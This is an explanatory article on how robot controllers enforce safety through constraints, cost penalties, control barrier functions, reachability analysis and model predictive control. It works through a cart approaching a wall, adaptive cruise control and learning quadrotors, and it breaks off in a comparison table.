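# Safety constraints and cost functions in robot control

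## What a robot controller is and two ways to make it safe

A robot controller is a program that reads a robot's sensors and sets its motor commands many times a second. Engineers have two basic ways to keep the robot from hurting anyone while it does its job. The first is a safety constraint, a condition that the robot's motion must satisfy, such as a minimum distance between its arm and a nearby person. The second is a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to every course of action. If unsafe behaviour raises that number, a controller designed to keep it low will tend to avoid such behaviour.

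Two research traditions use these tools. Control theory starts from a model of the robot and derives guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts more easily to new situations, but usually gives up formal guarantees. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) is a review that draws this contrast and tries to give both communities a common vocabulary, which they need because "cost" and "constraint" mean different things in each.

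### The feedback loop

Take a cart that rolls along a straight track towards a wall. Two numbers describe it at any moment: its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards the wall. Together they form the state. The controller cannot set either number directly. It can only choose an acceleration u, which is its action (control engineers also say "input"), and the motor and brakes confine that choice to a range, here −4 to 4 m/s². A dynamics model predicts the next state from the present state and the action. For the cart, school physics supplies one. Over a time step Δt:

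dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − vₖΔt − ½uₖΔt²

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + uₖΔt

Real carts deviate from such equations because wheels slip and floors slope. Control engineers usually keep the deterministic equation and add a disturbance term, while reinforcement learning researchers write a probability distribution over next states. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two notations and treats them as descriptions of the same underlying problem.

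A robot's controller, also called its policy, is the rule that picks the action. A fixed script such as "coast for one second, then brake" is open-loop control, and it may work only on the floor where someone timed it. A closed-loop policy measures the state, acts, and measures again. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle for modern learning robots: sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a low-level controller converts it into motor commands, and the next measurements show what happened.

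Measurements may not reveal the whole state, though. A camera image may show the shape of a cup but leave its mass and friction uncertain, as Gao and colleagues point out. Much of the theory of safe control ignores this difficulty. Brunke and colleagues, for instance, assume that the controller has direct, if noisy, measurements of the state. A guarantee proved on that assumption depends on how accurately the robot perceives the state.

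### The general problem

Brunke and colleagues write safe control as one optimisation problem. Over n time steps, find the policy π that minimises

J = lₙ(xₙ) + Σ lₖ(xₖ, uₖ), summed over k = 0, …, n − 1

subject to

xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), uₖ = πₖ(xₖ), a given starting state x₀, and the safety constraints.

Here x is the state, u the action, w random noise and f the dynamics model. Each lₖ is the cost of one step, and lₙ is a final cost that depends on where the robot ends up. If the cart has to stop at a loading point 20 cm from the wall, its step cost could be the squared distance from that point plus a small penalty for hard acceleration.

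Safety constraints can restrict the state (a car stays in its lane) or the action (a motor has a maximum torque). They can also require stability, for example that the robot's motion converges to a desired path. Designers may only partly know the cost, the dynamics and the constraints, so Brunke and colleagues split each of them into a part known beforehand and a part the robot has to learn from data.

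### Two meanings of "cost"

In optimal control, the cost J describes the task. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed, so maximising the reward means minimising the cost. A glossary in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) matches reinforcement learning terms with their optimal control equivalents, including agent with controller, action with control, and reward with the opposite of cost.

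Safe reinforcement learning uses the word "cost" differently. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a safety cost as a function of state and action, separate from the reward, with values between 0 and 1. It might be 1 whenever the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A cart that never moves has a safety cost of 0 but a high task cost. A cart that clips a wall while racing to its loading point may have a low task cost, but it incurs a safety cost when it hits the wall.

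The terminology is even more confusing because the safety cost normally enters the problem through a constraint. The learner maximises reward while keeping the expected total safety cost within a set limit, which is called a constrained Markov decision process. Model predictive control also combines a cost with constraints. It plans a short way ahead, applies the first action and plans again. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the standard version, in which the cost penalises deviation from a reference path and constraints keep every predicted state clear of obstacles.

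Most methods contain both a cost and a constraint, so the way to tell them apart is by where the designer puts the safety requirement. It can be a constraint on each state or action, a weighted term inside the task cost, or a budget on a safety cost during training.

Safety can also be enforced outside the policy, by a filter that checks each proposed action and changes it only when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such filters, opens with a case in which a human pilot played the role of the policy. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not depend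 on how the pilot made decisions, and a filter around a neural network likewise does not depend on how the network chooses actions. However, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that a filter can guarantee safety without addressing how to find the best policy that respects the constraints.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose the cart approaches at 2 m/s and its brakes can decelerate it at 4 m/s². A cart moving at speed v with constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which here is 4/8, or 0.5 m.

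The obvious safety constraint is that the distance never falls below zero, written d ≥ 0, or g(x) = −d ≤ 0 in the usual notation. When the cart is 0.3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, it satisfies the constraint because it has not touched anything. But even with full braking, it will hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s, and no policy can do better. Hobbs and colleagues call such states inevitable collision states and give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

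A safe set leaves these states out. It contains only states from which the robot can stay within its constraints for ever. For a cart moving towards the wall, the condition is

d ≥ v²/(2a),

while a cart that stands still or rolls away needs only d ≥ 0. Derajić derives this set for a robot and a wall and shows that it is the largest one possible: from every state outside it, a collision is certain. At 2 m/s and 0.5 m, the cart sits exactly on its edge.

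The spare distance is h = d − v²/(2a). Under full braking, d and the braking distance v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so h does not change. A cart at the edge of the set, where h = 0, stays at the edge if it brakes fully until it stops at the wall. If it brakes more gently, h becomes negative. The controller can therefore take any action while h is positive, and the cart will never leave the set as long as the controller brakes fully by the time h reaches zero. Control theorists call this property forward invariance, and control barrier functions turn it into a condition on every action.

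All of this assumes that a is correct and that the controller responds instantly. If a wet floor halves the braking to 2 m/s², the cart needs 1 m to stop. If the controller reacts a tenth of a second late, the cart travels another 0.2 m before braking, which raises the stopping distance from 0.5 m to 0.7 m. Hobbs and colleagues state the general rule that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

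The same wish can take the form of a penalty. Drop the condition and minimise instead

Σ [ task cost + w · max(0, vₖ²/(2a) − dₖ) ].

The added term is zero inside the safe set and grows with the shortfall in braking distance. The weight w sets how heavily that shortfall counts against the task cost. Suppose that the controller acts every 0.05 s, and that braking 0.1 s too late would lower the task cost by 1. The late-braking cart is short of braking distance by 0.1 m at one step and by 0.2 m at each of the next four, and then it hits the wall. The shortfalls add up to 0.9 m. With w = 1 the penalty is 0.9, which is less than the reduction in task cost, so late braking has the lower total cost even though it ends in a collision. With w = 10 the penalty is 9, so braking on time has the lower total cost. The formula doesn't determine the right weight, and a weight that suits one task cost can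 fail when the task changes.

Penalties have the advantage of still producing an action when the constraint cannot be met. If the cart starts at 0.3 m and 2 m/s, the constrained problem has no solution, and an optimiser that enforces the constraint returns no action. The penalised problem still ranks the options and, with a large enough weight, ranks full braking first. Designers often combine constraints and penalties for this sort of reason. According to Brunke and colleagues, limits on actions are typically hard constraints, which allow no violation, while limits on states may be soft constraints, which allow violations but penalise them.

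### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues define three levels of safety, with level III the strongest. The constraint function cₖ is positive when the robot violates the constraint at step k. For the cart, cₖ = v²/(2a) − d.

| Level | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| III | Guaranteed at every step | cₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 for all k |
| II | Satisfied with probability p | Pr[cₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0] ≥ p for all k |
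| I | Encouraged | cₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ ε, with a penalty on ε ≥ 0; or E[Σ cₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)] ≤ B |

The probability in level II applies to each step separately. If a robot is safe with probability 0.99 at every step, and the steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. Mestres and colleagues use a stricter measure, the probability that the robot stays within the allowed region for the entire run. This is surely the right measure for a drone that must not hit anything.

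The last entry in the table, a bound B on the expected total cost, is a precise mathematical condition, but it counts as encouragement because it limits only the total cost of a run, averaged over many runs. Suppose every unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 1 per run. A policy that takes one unsafe step in every run meets the budget, and so does a policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in one run out of 100 and none in the others. Neither policy satisfies the constraint at every step. If c can also be negative, ample clearance early in a run can offset a collision later. Safety costs between 0 and 1, as Wachi and colleagues define them, rule out this last problem.

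For small budgets, level I is arguably too harsh a label. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that connects the two kinds of promise:

Pr[at least one unsafe step] ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of runs can contain a violation. But a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. A policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in one run out of 100, and none in the others, has only a 1% chance of violation, yet it averages one unsafe step per run, twenty times the 0.05 limit. Mestres and colleagues therefore treat the two formulations as related but not equivalent.

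The inequality also has conditions that are easy to overlook in practice. The budget must be below 1 to give a useful bound on the probability. The count must be undiscounted, but reinforcement learning often multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts as about 0.05 of a collision. The true expected count must be within the budget, and a finite number of test runs can only estimate it.

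### Policies that learn

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, whereas the cart's policy could come straight from a formula. The learner acts, receives a reward after each action, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. This method generally needs no dynamics model beforehand, which is a large part of its appeal for robots that are hard to model. But the learner has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some will be unsafe.

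Behaviour cloning trains a policy without a reward. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records what the robot observes and which actions the person chooses. Supervised learning then adjusts the policy so that its actions match the recorded ones. In this basic form, the training objective measures how closely the policy imitates the demonstrator and includes neither a task cost nor a safety constraint.

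A robot foundation model is a large pretrained model that controls robots across many tasks, usually on text commands. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* that developers train such models by behaviour cloning. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the apple in the box", and produces robot actions. In the feedback loop, it is a policy. Its inputs are pixels and words, sometimes with readings from the robot's joints, so another part of the system has to supply a distance like the cart's d before anyone can write a constraint on it.

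## Constraints in a car's cruise control: control barrier functions

Replacing the cart's wall with a moving car turns the problem into adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down behind slower traffic. It is a standard example for control barrier functions. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) covers a lead car that drives at constant speed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) allows the lead car to brake and accelerate. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) reviews the theory and its uses in robotics.

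Three numbers make up the state: the car's own speed v, the lead car's speed vₗ, and the gap D between them. The action is the force at the wheels, but the arithmetic is easier with the acceleration a that this force produces:

dD/dt = vₗ − v, dv/dt = a

Leaving out air drag does little harm. With the 2014 paper's parameters, drag slows a 1,650 kg car by about 0.12 m/s² at 20 m/s, which adds slightly to the braking.

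The safety requirement is an old driving rule, "half the speedometer": the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. In metres and seconds this means D ≥ 1.8v, a headway of 1.8 seconds. The safe set therefore contains the states where

h = D − 1.8v ≥ 0.

### Forward invariance and the barrier condition

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo found a test for forward invariance, the property that a system which starts in a set never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the theory to this test. The set where h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when ḣ, the rate at which h changes, is at least zero at every point of the set's boundary, provided that the gradient of h is not zero there.

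Nagumo's test applies only at the boundary. A controller based on it would not respond to the lead car until h reached zero, and would then brake abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues point out that such controllers can also chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Some earlier barrier methods instead required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is too strict for cruise control because a driver 100 m behind the lead car could never use up any of the spare distance.

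A control barrier function relaxes the requirement inside the set:

ḣ ≥ −γh, with γ > 0.

The margin h may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets, and at h = 0 the condition becomes Nagumo's. The proof takes one line. The derivative of h·e^(γt) is (ḣ + γh)·e^(γt), which the condition keeps from going negative, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

With γ = 1 per second, a margin of 4 m is still at least 1.47 m one second later and never reaches zero. The general theory allows any strictly increasing function α(h) with α(0) = 0 in place of γh.

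The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one available action satisfies the condition. Ames, Coogan and colleagues state the theorem for dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly. Any Lipschitz continuous controller (roughly, one whose output changes without jumps) that always satisfies the condition makes the set forward invariant. Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the robot inside it, then h satisfies the condition for some α, so for these sets the condition is no stricter than safety requires.

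The condition is also useful outside the set, where h is negative. There it requires ḣ to be positive, so the controller brings the car back toward the set. This matters in practice because noise and modelling errors will sometimes push a real car across the boundary. It is also a reason to prefer h to the function in the 2014 paper, B = −log(h/(1 + h)), which grows to infinity at the boundary and is undefined beyond it.

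### The quadratic program

The condition leaves many actions open, and a second rule has to choose among them. Suppose that some other controller, which could be a human driver or a neural network, wants the acceleration a_want. The filter solves

minimise (a − a_want)² subject to vₗ − v − 1.8a ≥ −γh.

In the cruise control example, the left side of the constraint is ḣ. A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues cite controllers of this type that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. For one car with unlimited braking, the solution is the smaller of a_want and (vₗ − v + γh)/1.8.

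Engineers call such a program a safety filter, as *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) notes. When it has to intervene, it substitutes the closest safe action. (Predictive safety filters, which plan a short way ahead before they intervene, are a branch of model predictive control.)

The cruise control papers go a step further and put the speed target into the same program. Written with h in place of B, it reads: choose a and δ to minimise a² + pδ², subject to

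2(v − v_d)a ≤ −c(v − v_d)² + δ

vₗ − v − 1.8a ≥ −γh.

The first constraint concerns the target speed v_d. Its left side is the rate at which the squared speed error changes, and with δ = 0 the error would have to shrink exponentially. The slack variable δ makes this constraint soft by letting the car fall short of that rate, with a penalty weighted by p. The safe-distance constraint has no slack, so it is hard. When a slow car ahead makes the two constraints conflict, the controller therefore relaxes the speed constraint, whatever the value of p.

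The slack δ matters even on an empty road. Both papers set c = 10, so at 20 m/s with a target of 24 m/s, the speed constraint with δ = 0 would require an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of free fall.

In the 2014 simulation, the car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a car doing 13.9 m/s, with a target speed of 24 m/s. It speeds up towards the target, closes in on the lead car, and then settles at that car's speed while maintaining the headway. Ames, Coogan and colleagues also show the method on hardware, but only at a small scale, with a wheeled Khepera robot that stays in its lane and follows another robot at a fixed headway.

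A robot that stops permanently in front of an obstacle still satisfies its safety constraint, so keeping the distance does not ensure that it reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the program can create resting points away from the goal that attract the robot.

### One step behind a slower car

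Take a car at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another that drives at 15 m/s, and let γ be 1 per second. The margin is h = 40 − 36 = 4 m, and the gap closes at 5 m/s. The condition becomes

−5 − 1.8a ≥ −4, so a ≤ −1/1.8 ≈ −0.56 m/s².

If the speed controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter brakes gently at 0.56 m/s² instead. If the driver is already braking at 1 m/s², the filter leaves the braking unchanged.

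The gain γ determines how early the braking starts. With γ = 2 the limit is +1.67 m/s², so the car may still accelerate and will have to brake harder later. With γ = 0.5 it must brake at 1.67 m/s² immediately. In theory all three cars are equally safe, because the proof holds for every positive γ.

For γ = 1, the manoeuvre has an exact solution. If the speed controller keeps commanding acceleration and the lead car holds 15 m/s, the braking peaks at about 1.35 m/s² after 1.1 seconds and then fades as the speeds converge.

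### When the brakes are too weak

So far the car could brake as hard as the formula required, but Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada limit acceleration and braking to 0.3 g, or 2.94 m/s², for passenger comfort. On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition requires a deceleration of at least (v − vₗ)/1.8. Braking at 2.94 m/s² is therefore enough only while the closing speed, v − vₗ, is below 1.8 × 2.94, or about 5.3 m/s.

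A car at 25 m/s that is 45 m behind one at 15 m/s is exactly on the boundary, and it would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² to keep h from becoming negative. The comfort limit rules out braking that hard, so the quadratic program has no solution. Under the hardest braking allowed, h falls to −3.8 m after 1.6 seconds before it recovers. The cars do not collide, since they are still 28 m apart when their speeds match, but the controller fails to maintain the required headway of 1.8 seconds. D − 1.8v is not a control barrier function for this car, because at some states no available action satisfies the condition.

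The remedy is to change h. Under full braking at b = 2.94 m/s², the car loses (v − vₗ)²/(2b) of its gap before it has slowed to the lead car's speed. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada subtract this distance in advance:

h_F = D − 1.8v − (v − vₗ)²/(2b).

Like the cart's braking distance, the new term shrinks under full braking exactly as fast as the gap closes, so h_F rises at 1.8b, or 5.3 m/s. As long as the car is closing in, some allowed action always satisfies the condition. In the simulation, the car with the new function stays within the force limits throughout, starts braking earlier and keeps a longer gap.

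This function is more cautious than necessary because it requires enough headway for the car's present speed, although the car will have slowed down by the time it needs that headway. In the earlier example, with a gap of 40 m, the car at 20 m/s and the lead car at 15 m/s, h_F is about −0.25, just outside the new safe set. Yet the filter based on plain D − 1.8v never had to brake harder than 1.35 m/s². Ames, Xu and colleagues derive a less cautious function by taking the smallest headway margin that occurs during full braking. If the follower can brake at least as hard as the lead car, their function equals D − 1.8v unless the closing speed exceeds 1.8b.

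Their formula also covers a lead car that may brake without warning. The table gives the gap each function requires when b = 0.3 g.

| Own speed / lead speed | D − 1.8v | 2014 function | 2016 function, lead holds its speed | 2016 function, lead may brake at 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 15 m/s | 36.0 m | 40.2 m | 36.0 m | 36.0 m |
| 25 / 15 m/s | 45.0 m | 62.0 m | 48.8 m | 72.7 m |

At the higher speed, the assumption about the other driver adds 24 m to the required gap, and this assumption cannot be determined from measurements of the present state. The derivation also assumes the follower reacts without delay. In their simulations, Ames, Xu and colleagues use a braking limit of 0.25 g, which lowers the critical closing speed to 4.4 m/s.

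Ames, Coogan and colleagues turn the idea into a general method. They choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, predict where it leads from each state, and define h as the smallest safety margin along that path. Under mild technical conditions, h is a valid control barrier function because the manoeuvre is always an acceptable action. The size of the safe set depends on how good the manoeuvre is. Full braking is clearly the best one for a car on a straight road, but nobody can name the best one in advance for a drone among obstacles.

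### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the best manoeuvre and the largest safe set together. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a game between two players. The controller acts to keep the robot out of an unsafe region, and the disturbance, which may stand for wind, model error or another driver, acts to force it in. The disturbance can also respond instantly to the controller's choice. Real wind does not do this, but a controller that keeps the robot safe against the worst possible disturbance also keeps it safe against any weaker one.

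Let l(x) be the safety margin at state x, negative where the robot has failed. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts at x and both sides play perfectly. A computer can find it by starting from V = l and repeatedly replacing the value at each state by

V(x) ← min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) },

where u is the action, w the disturbance and x′ the state one time step later. Each pass looks one step further into the future. When the values stop changing, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the controller can guarantee to stay. In continuous time this recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name. For the cart, with distance to the wall as the margin, V is simply the spare distance d − v²/(2a) while it moves towards the wall.

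Few robots allow such a formula, so the computer stores V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each variable, cruise control with its three variables needs a million values. A robot with six variables needs 10¹², or four terabytes at four bytes each, and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴. Each additional variable multiplies the number of values by 100, and researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that grid methods are typically practical only below six dimensions.

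Splitting a system into smaller, loosely connected parts helps when the dynamics allow it. Bansal and colleagues describe results for quadrotor models with six and ten dimensions. A newer approach replaces the grid with a neural network. DeepReach, the best-known example, trains a network to reduce the error in the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states, as *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions.

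Using a neural network removes the method's guarantee, at least in its simple form. According to *ConDR* (2026), neural methods recover the exact value only as the equation error approaches zero over the whole domain, so a real control system needs extra protection against the network's errors. A small average error doesn't ensure safety if the errors occur at the edge of the safe set, where the filter must determine whether to intervene.

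### A quadrotor that learns in mid-air

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used reachability to let a real drone learn by trial and error. Their filter allows the learning controller any action while V(x) > 0 and switches to the computed safe action once V(x) reaches zero, much as the F-16's automatic system took over from its unconscious pilot.

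The vehicle was a quadrotor that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m. The safety model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and allowed for an unknown acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. A separate onboard controller handled sideways motion, and cameras in the room measured the drone's position. The task was to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

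The team started the drone in mid-air with all the learner's weights at zero, so it fell at first. Near the floor the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the ground. For a while it stayed at the edge of the safe set as the learner and the filter gave conflicting commands. After about 40 seconds the learner got the drone to climb towards its target, and after 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the reference. It never crashed, and by then the filter was intervening only during the fast descents.

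The filter's repeated interventions near the floor slowed learning, because data gathered while the filter was overriding the learner contained little information about the learner's own policy. A barrier condition that restricts the action gradually as the system approaches the boundary might reduce this chattering. Fisac and colleagues considered a milder correction, the safe action closest to the learner's, but chose the one that raises V fastest because it leaves more room for model error.

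Another flight tested what happens when the model is wrong. The team placed a fan on the ground and pointed it slightly upwards at a lighter quadrotor, so that the airflow grew stronger near the ground. The safety model allowed for ±2 m/s² of unknown acceleration but not for this disturbance. With the basic filter, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly.

An additional check prevented every collision in the fan test. During flight, the drone compared its measured acceleration with the prediction and kept a running estimate of the probability that the true disturbance lay within the assumed bounds. When this probability fell below a threshold, the safe action took over early, and the drone stayed away from the disturbed air. The check gives only a local guarantee that, with at least the threshold probability, the safe action will not reduce V at the current state. The test result is encouraging,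 but it comes from one vehicle moving in one dimension.

### Four conditions on the guarantee

A false model caused the crashes in front of the fan, and the car's model can be false too. On a 2% downhill slope, the car accelerates about 0.2 m/s² more than commanded. The barrier condition then holds only up to an error of 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 m/s, and with γ = 1 the margin can sink to −0.36 m. The violation stays small because the condition pushes the car back towards the safe set. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) developed this robustness into a theory in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*.

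Robust control barrier functions require the condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites a version by Jankovic from 2018. For the car 40 m behind, reserving 0.2 m/s² for the slope lowers the limit from −0.56 to −0.76 m/s². Fisac and colleagues stress that the bound must be chosen carefully, because a large bound shrinks the safe set, while real disturbances may exceed a small one. Adaptive methods adjust the condition as circumstances change. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2021) tests two of them on cruise control with varying road conditions and noisy dynamics.

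The guarantee also depends on knowing the state. Suppose the radar reads the gap 1 m too long and the lead car's speed 0.5 m/s too high. The filter still computes a limit of −0.56 m/s², while the true limit is −1.39 m/s². Most robust methods do not cover this error because they assume the controller knows the true state, as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) observes. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced measurement-robust control barrier functions, which require a single action that is safe for every state consistent with the measurement. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the idea on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. The method needs a known bound on the estimation error. An engineer can get this bound from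 a radar's data sheet, but a neural network that infers distances from images does not come with one.

The designer also has to write the constraint function, and it protects only against what it describes. D − 1.8v describes the gap to the car ahead, so it does not protect pedestrians. Even a correct description may need more work before a filter can use it. If the designer had asked for a fixed gap of 5 m, with h = D − 5, then ḣ = vₗ − v would not contain the acceleration, which is the quantity the filter adjusts. Exponential control barrier functions solve this by placing the condition on the second derivative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues use them to make a simulated walking robot place its feet on stepping stones, where an error of a few centimetres means a fall. Polynomial optimisation, evasive manoeuvres and reachability can help to construct h, but only after someone has specified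 which states are unsafe.

Braking limits can leave the car with no safe action. The function h_F is one way to address this. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* presents another, also tested on cruise control, which adjusts the functions that play the role of γh until an action can satisfy both the condition and the control limits. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a safe action exists even when actions are limited and the state estimate contains errors.

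All these results assume that the robot starts inside the safe set, which isn't always true in traffic. If a car at 15 m/s cuts in 20 m ahead of one at 20 m/s, h drops to −16 m at once, and the condition with γ = 1 requires braking at 11.7 m/s², more than 1 g. Comfortable braking at 0.3 g would match the speeds after the gap shrinks by 4.3 m, so a crash is far from certain, but the program has no solution. As with the cart that starts too close to the wall, the designer can restore a solution by adding a slack variable to the safe-distance constraint and penalizing it much more heavily than the slack on speed.

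## Constraints and costs in model predictive control: cart-pole, quadrotor and rally car

The barrier condition in the cruise control example restricts only the present action, so the designer must work out beforehand how much distance the car will need later and build it into h. Model predictive control (MPC) calculates this while the robot moves, by planning a short way ahead at every control step. It doesn't need a formula for the largest safe set or a grid of stored values, but the computer must solve an optimisation problem many times a second.

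### One MPC cycle

Take the cart again, rolling towards the wall at 2 m/s with brakes that can decelerate it at 4 m/s². Suppose its task is to keep moving at 2 m/s, so that the task cost is the squared difference from that speed. The controller acts every 0.05 s and plans N = 4 steps ahead, which gives it a horizon of 0.2 s. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Measure the distance d and the speed v.
2. Use the dynamics model to predict the four states that would follow from a candidate sequence of accelerations u₀, u₁, u₂, u₃.
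3. Search for the sequence with the lowest total cost among those that keep d ≥ 0 in every predicted state and every acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s².
4. Apply u₀ for 0.05 s, then start again from a new measurement.

Each plan is an open-loop sequence of actions, but the cart carries out only the first one before the next measurement, so the controller as a whole is closed-loop.

A four-step horizon is too short for this cart. At 0.4 m from the wall, the cart can coast for the plan's full 0.2 s and only just reach the wall. That plan satisfies every constraint at zero cost, so the controller lets the cart coast. One step later the cart is 0.3 m away, and even under full braking it would travel 0.32 m within the horizon. The optimisation now has no solution, and a collision is certain. To stop in time, the cart had to start braking at least 0.5 m from the wall, but at that distance the wall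 was still beyond the end of the plan.

A longer horizon would help, since the cart can stop in half a second. But each added step gives the optimiser more variables, and a faster robot needs more steps.

### Terminal safe sets and recursive feasibility

The usual remedy is to require the last predicted state to lie in a terminal safe set, from which a known, simple controller can keep the robot within its constraints forever. For the cart, the set d ≥ v²/8 works, with full braking to a standstill as the simple controller. A much smaller set, in which the cart is standing still short of the wall, also works if the horizon is long enough for the cart to stop.

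With the terminal set d ≥ v²/8, the cart may still coast for one step when it is 0.6 m from the wall, because braking for the other three steps would leave it 0.245 m away at 1.4 m/s, exactly on the edge of the set. At 0.5 m, full braking is the only plan left, and the cart stops in time.

The terminal set gives MPC recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it will have one at the next step too. Suppose the plan u₀, u₁, …, u_N−1 satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set. The robot applies u₀ and arrives at the predicted state x₁. From there, it can use the rest of the old plan, u₁ to u_N−1, followed by one action of the simple controller. This new plan is safe because the old plan satisfied the constraints and the simple controller keeps the robot in the terminal set. The optimiser may still find a plan with a lower cost.

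This argument assumes that the first problem has a solution and that the robot arrives exactly at x₁. Because of the second assumption, the guarantee covers only the nominal prediction, which leaves out disturbances. If the old plan ran along the edge of a constraint, a small push could leave the robot with no safe plan.

### Tube MPC

Tube MPC adds room for such pushes. The optimiser plans a nominal path z with nominal actions ū, and a simple feedback controller steers the real state x back towards it:

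u = ū + K(x − z).

If the disturbance has a known bound, the error x − z stays within a bounded set Ω, called the tube. Suppose a disturbance can shift the cart by up to 1 cm per step, and the feedback halves the existing error at each step. The error then never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 cm. Without feedback, it could reach 20 cm after 20 steps.

The optimiser then tightens the constraints by the size of the tube, as Brunke and colleagues set out:

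zᵢ ∈ X ⊖ Ω, ūᵢ ∈ U ⊖ KΩ, z_N ∈ X_term.

Here X and U are the allowed states and actions, and X ⊖ Ω is the set of states that stay in X no matter which error from Ω is added. The cart's nominal path must stay 2 cm clear of the wall, and the plan must reserve some braking for the feedback. The real cart then satisfies the original constraints for every disturbance within the bound.

A cautious bound on the disturbance produces a wide tube, which reduces performance because the hard constraints take priority over the task cost, however much time or energy that wastes. Brunke and colleagues describe learning as a way to reduce this waste, since data from the robot can correct the model and shrink the disturbance the tube has to cover.

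### A comparison on the same cart-pole and quadrotor

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a set of simulations for comparing such controllers with reinforcement learning. One simulates a cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole. Another simulates a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. The cart-pole's state has four numbers and the quadrotor's has six. Users can add their own constraints, noise, pushes or incorrect masses.

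The learned-model controller, GP-MPC, started with a model that overestimated the physical parameters by 150%. It used data to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error estimate with each prediction, and tightened the constraints where that estimate was large. The reinforcement learning methods, PPO and SAC, trained neural networks without a dynamics model. PPO also ran with a "safety layer", a filter that uses pre-trained networks to estimate how an action will affect each constraint. The last method was a control barrier function (CBF) filter that started from the same wrong model as GP-MPC and learned to correct it.

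| Method | Dynamics model supplied | Treatment of constraints | Violations on the cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MPC | Yes, with wrong parameters | Hard, tightened by estimated model error | Low after little data |
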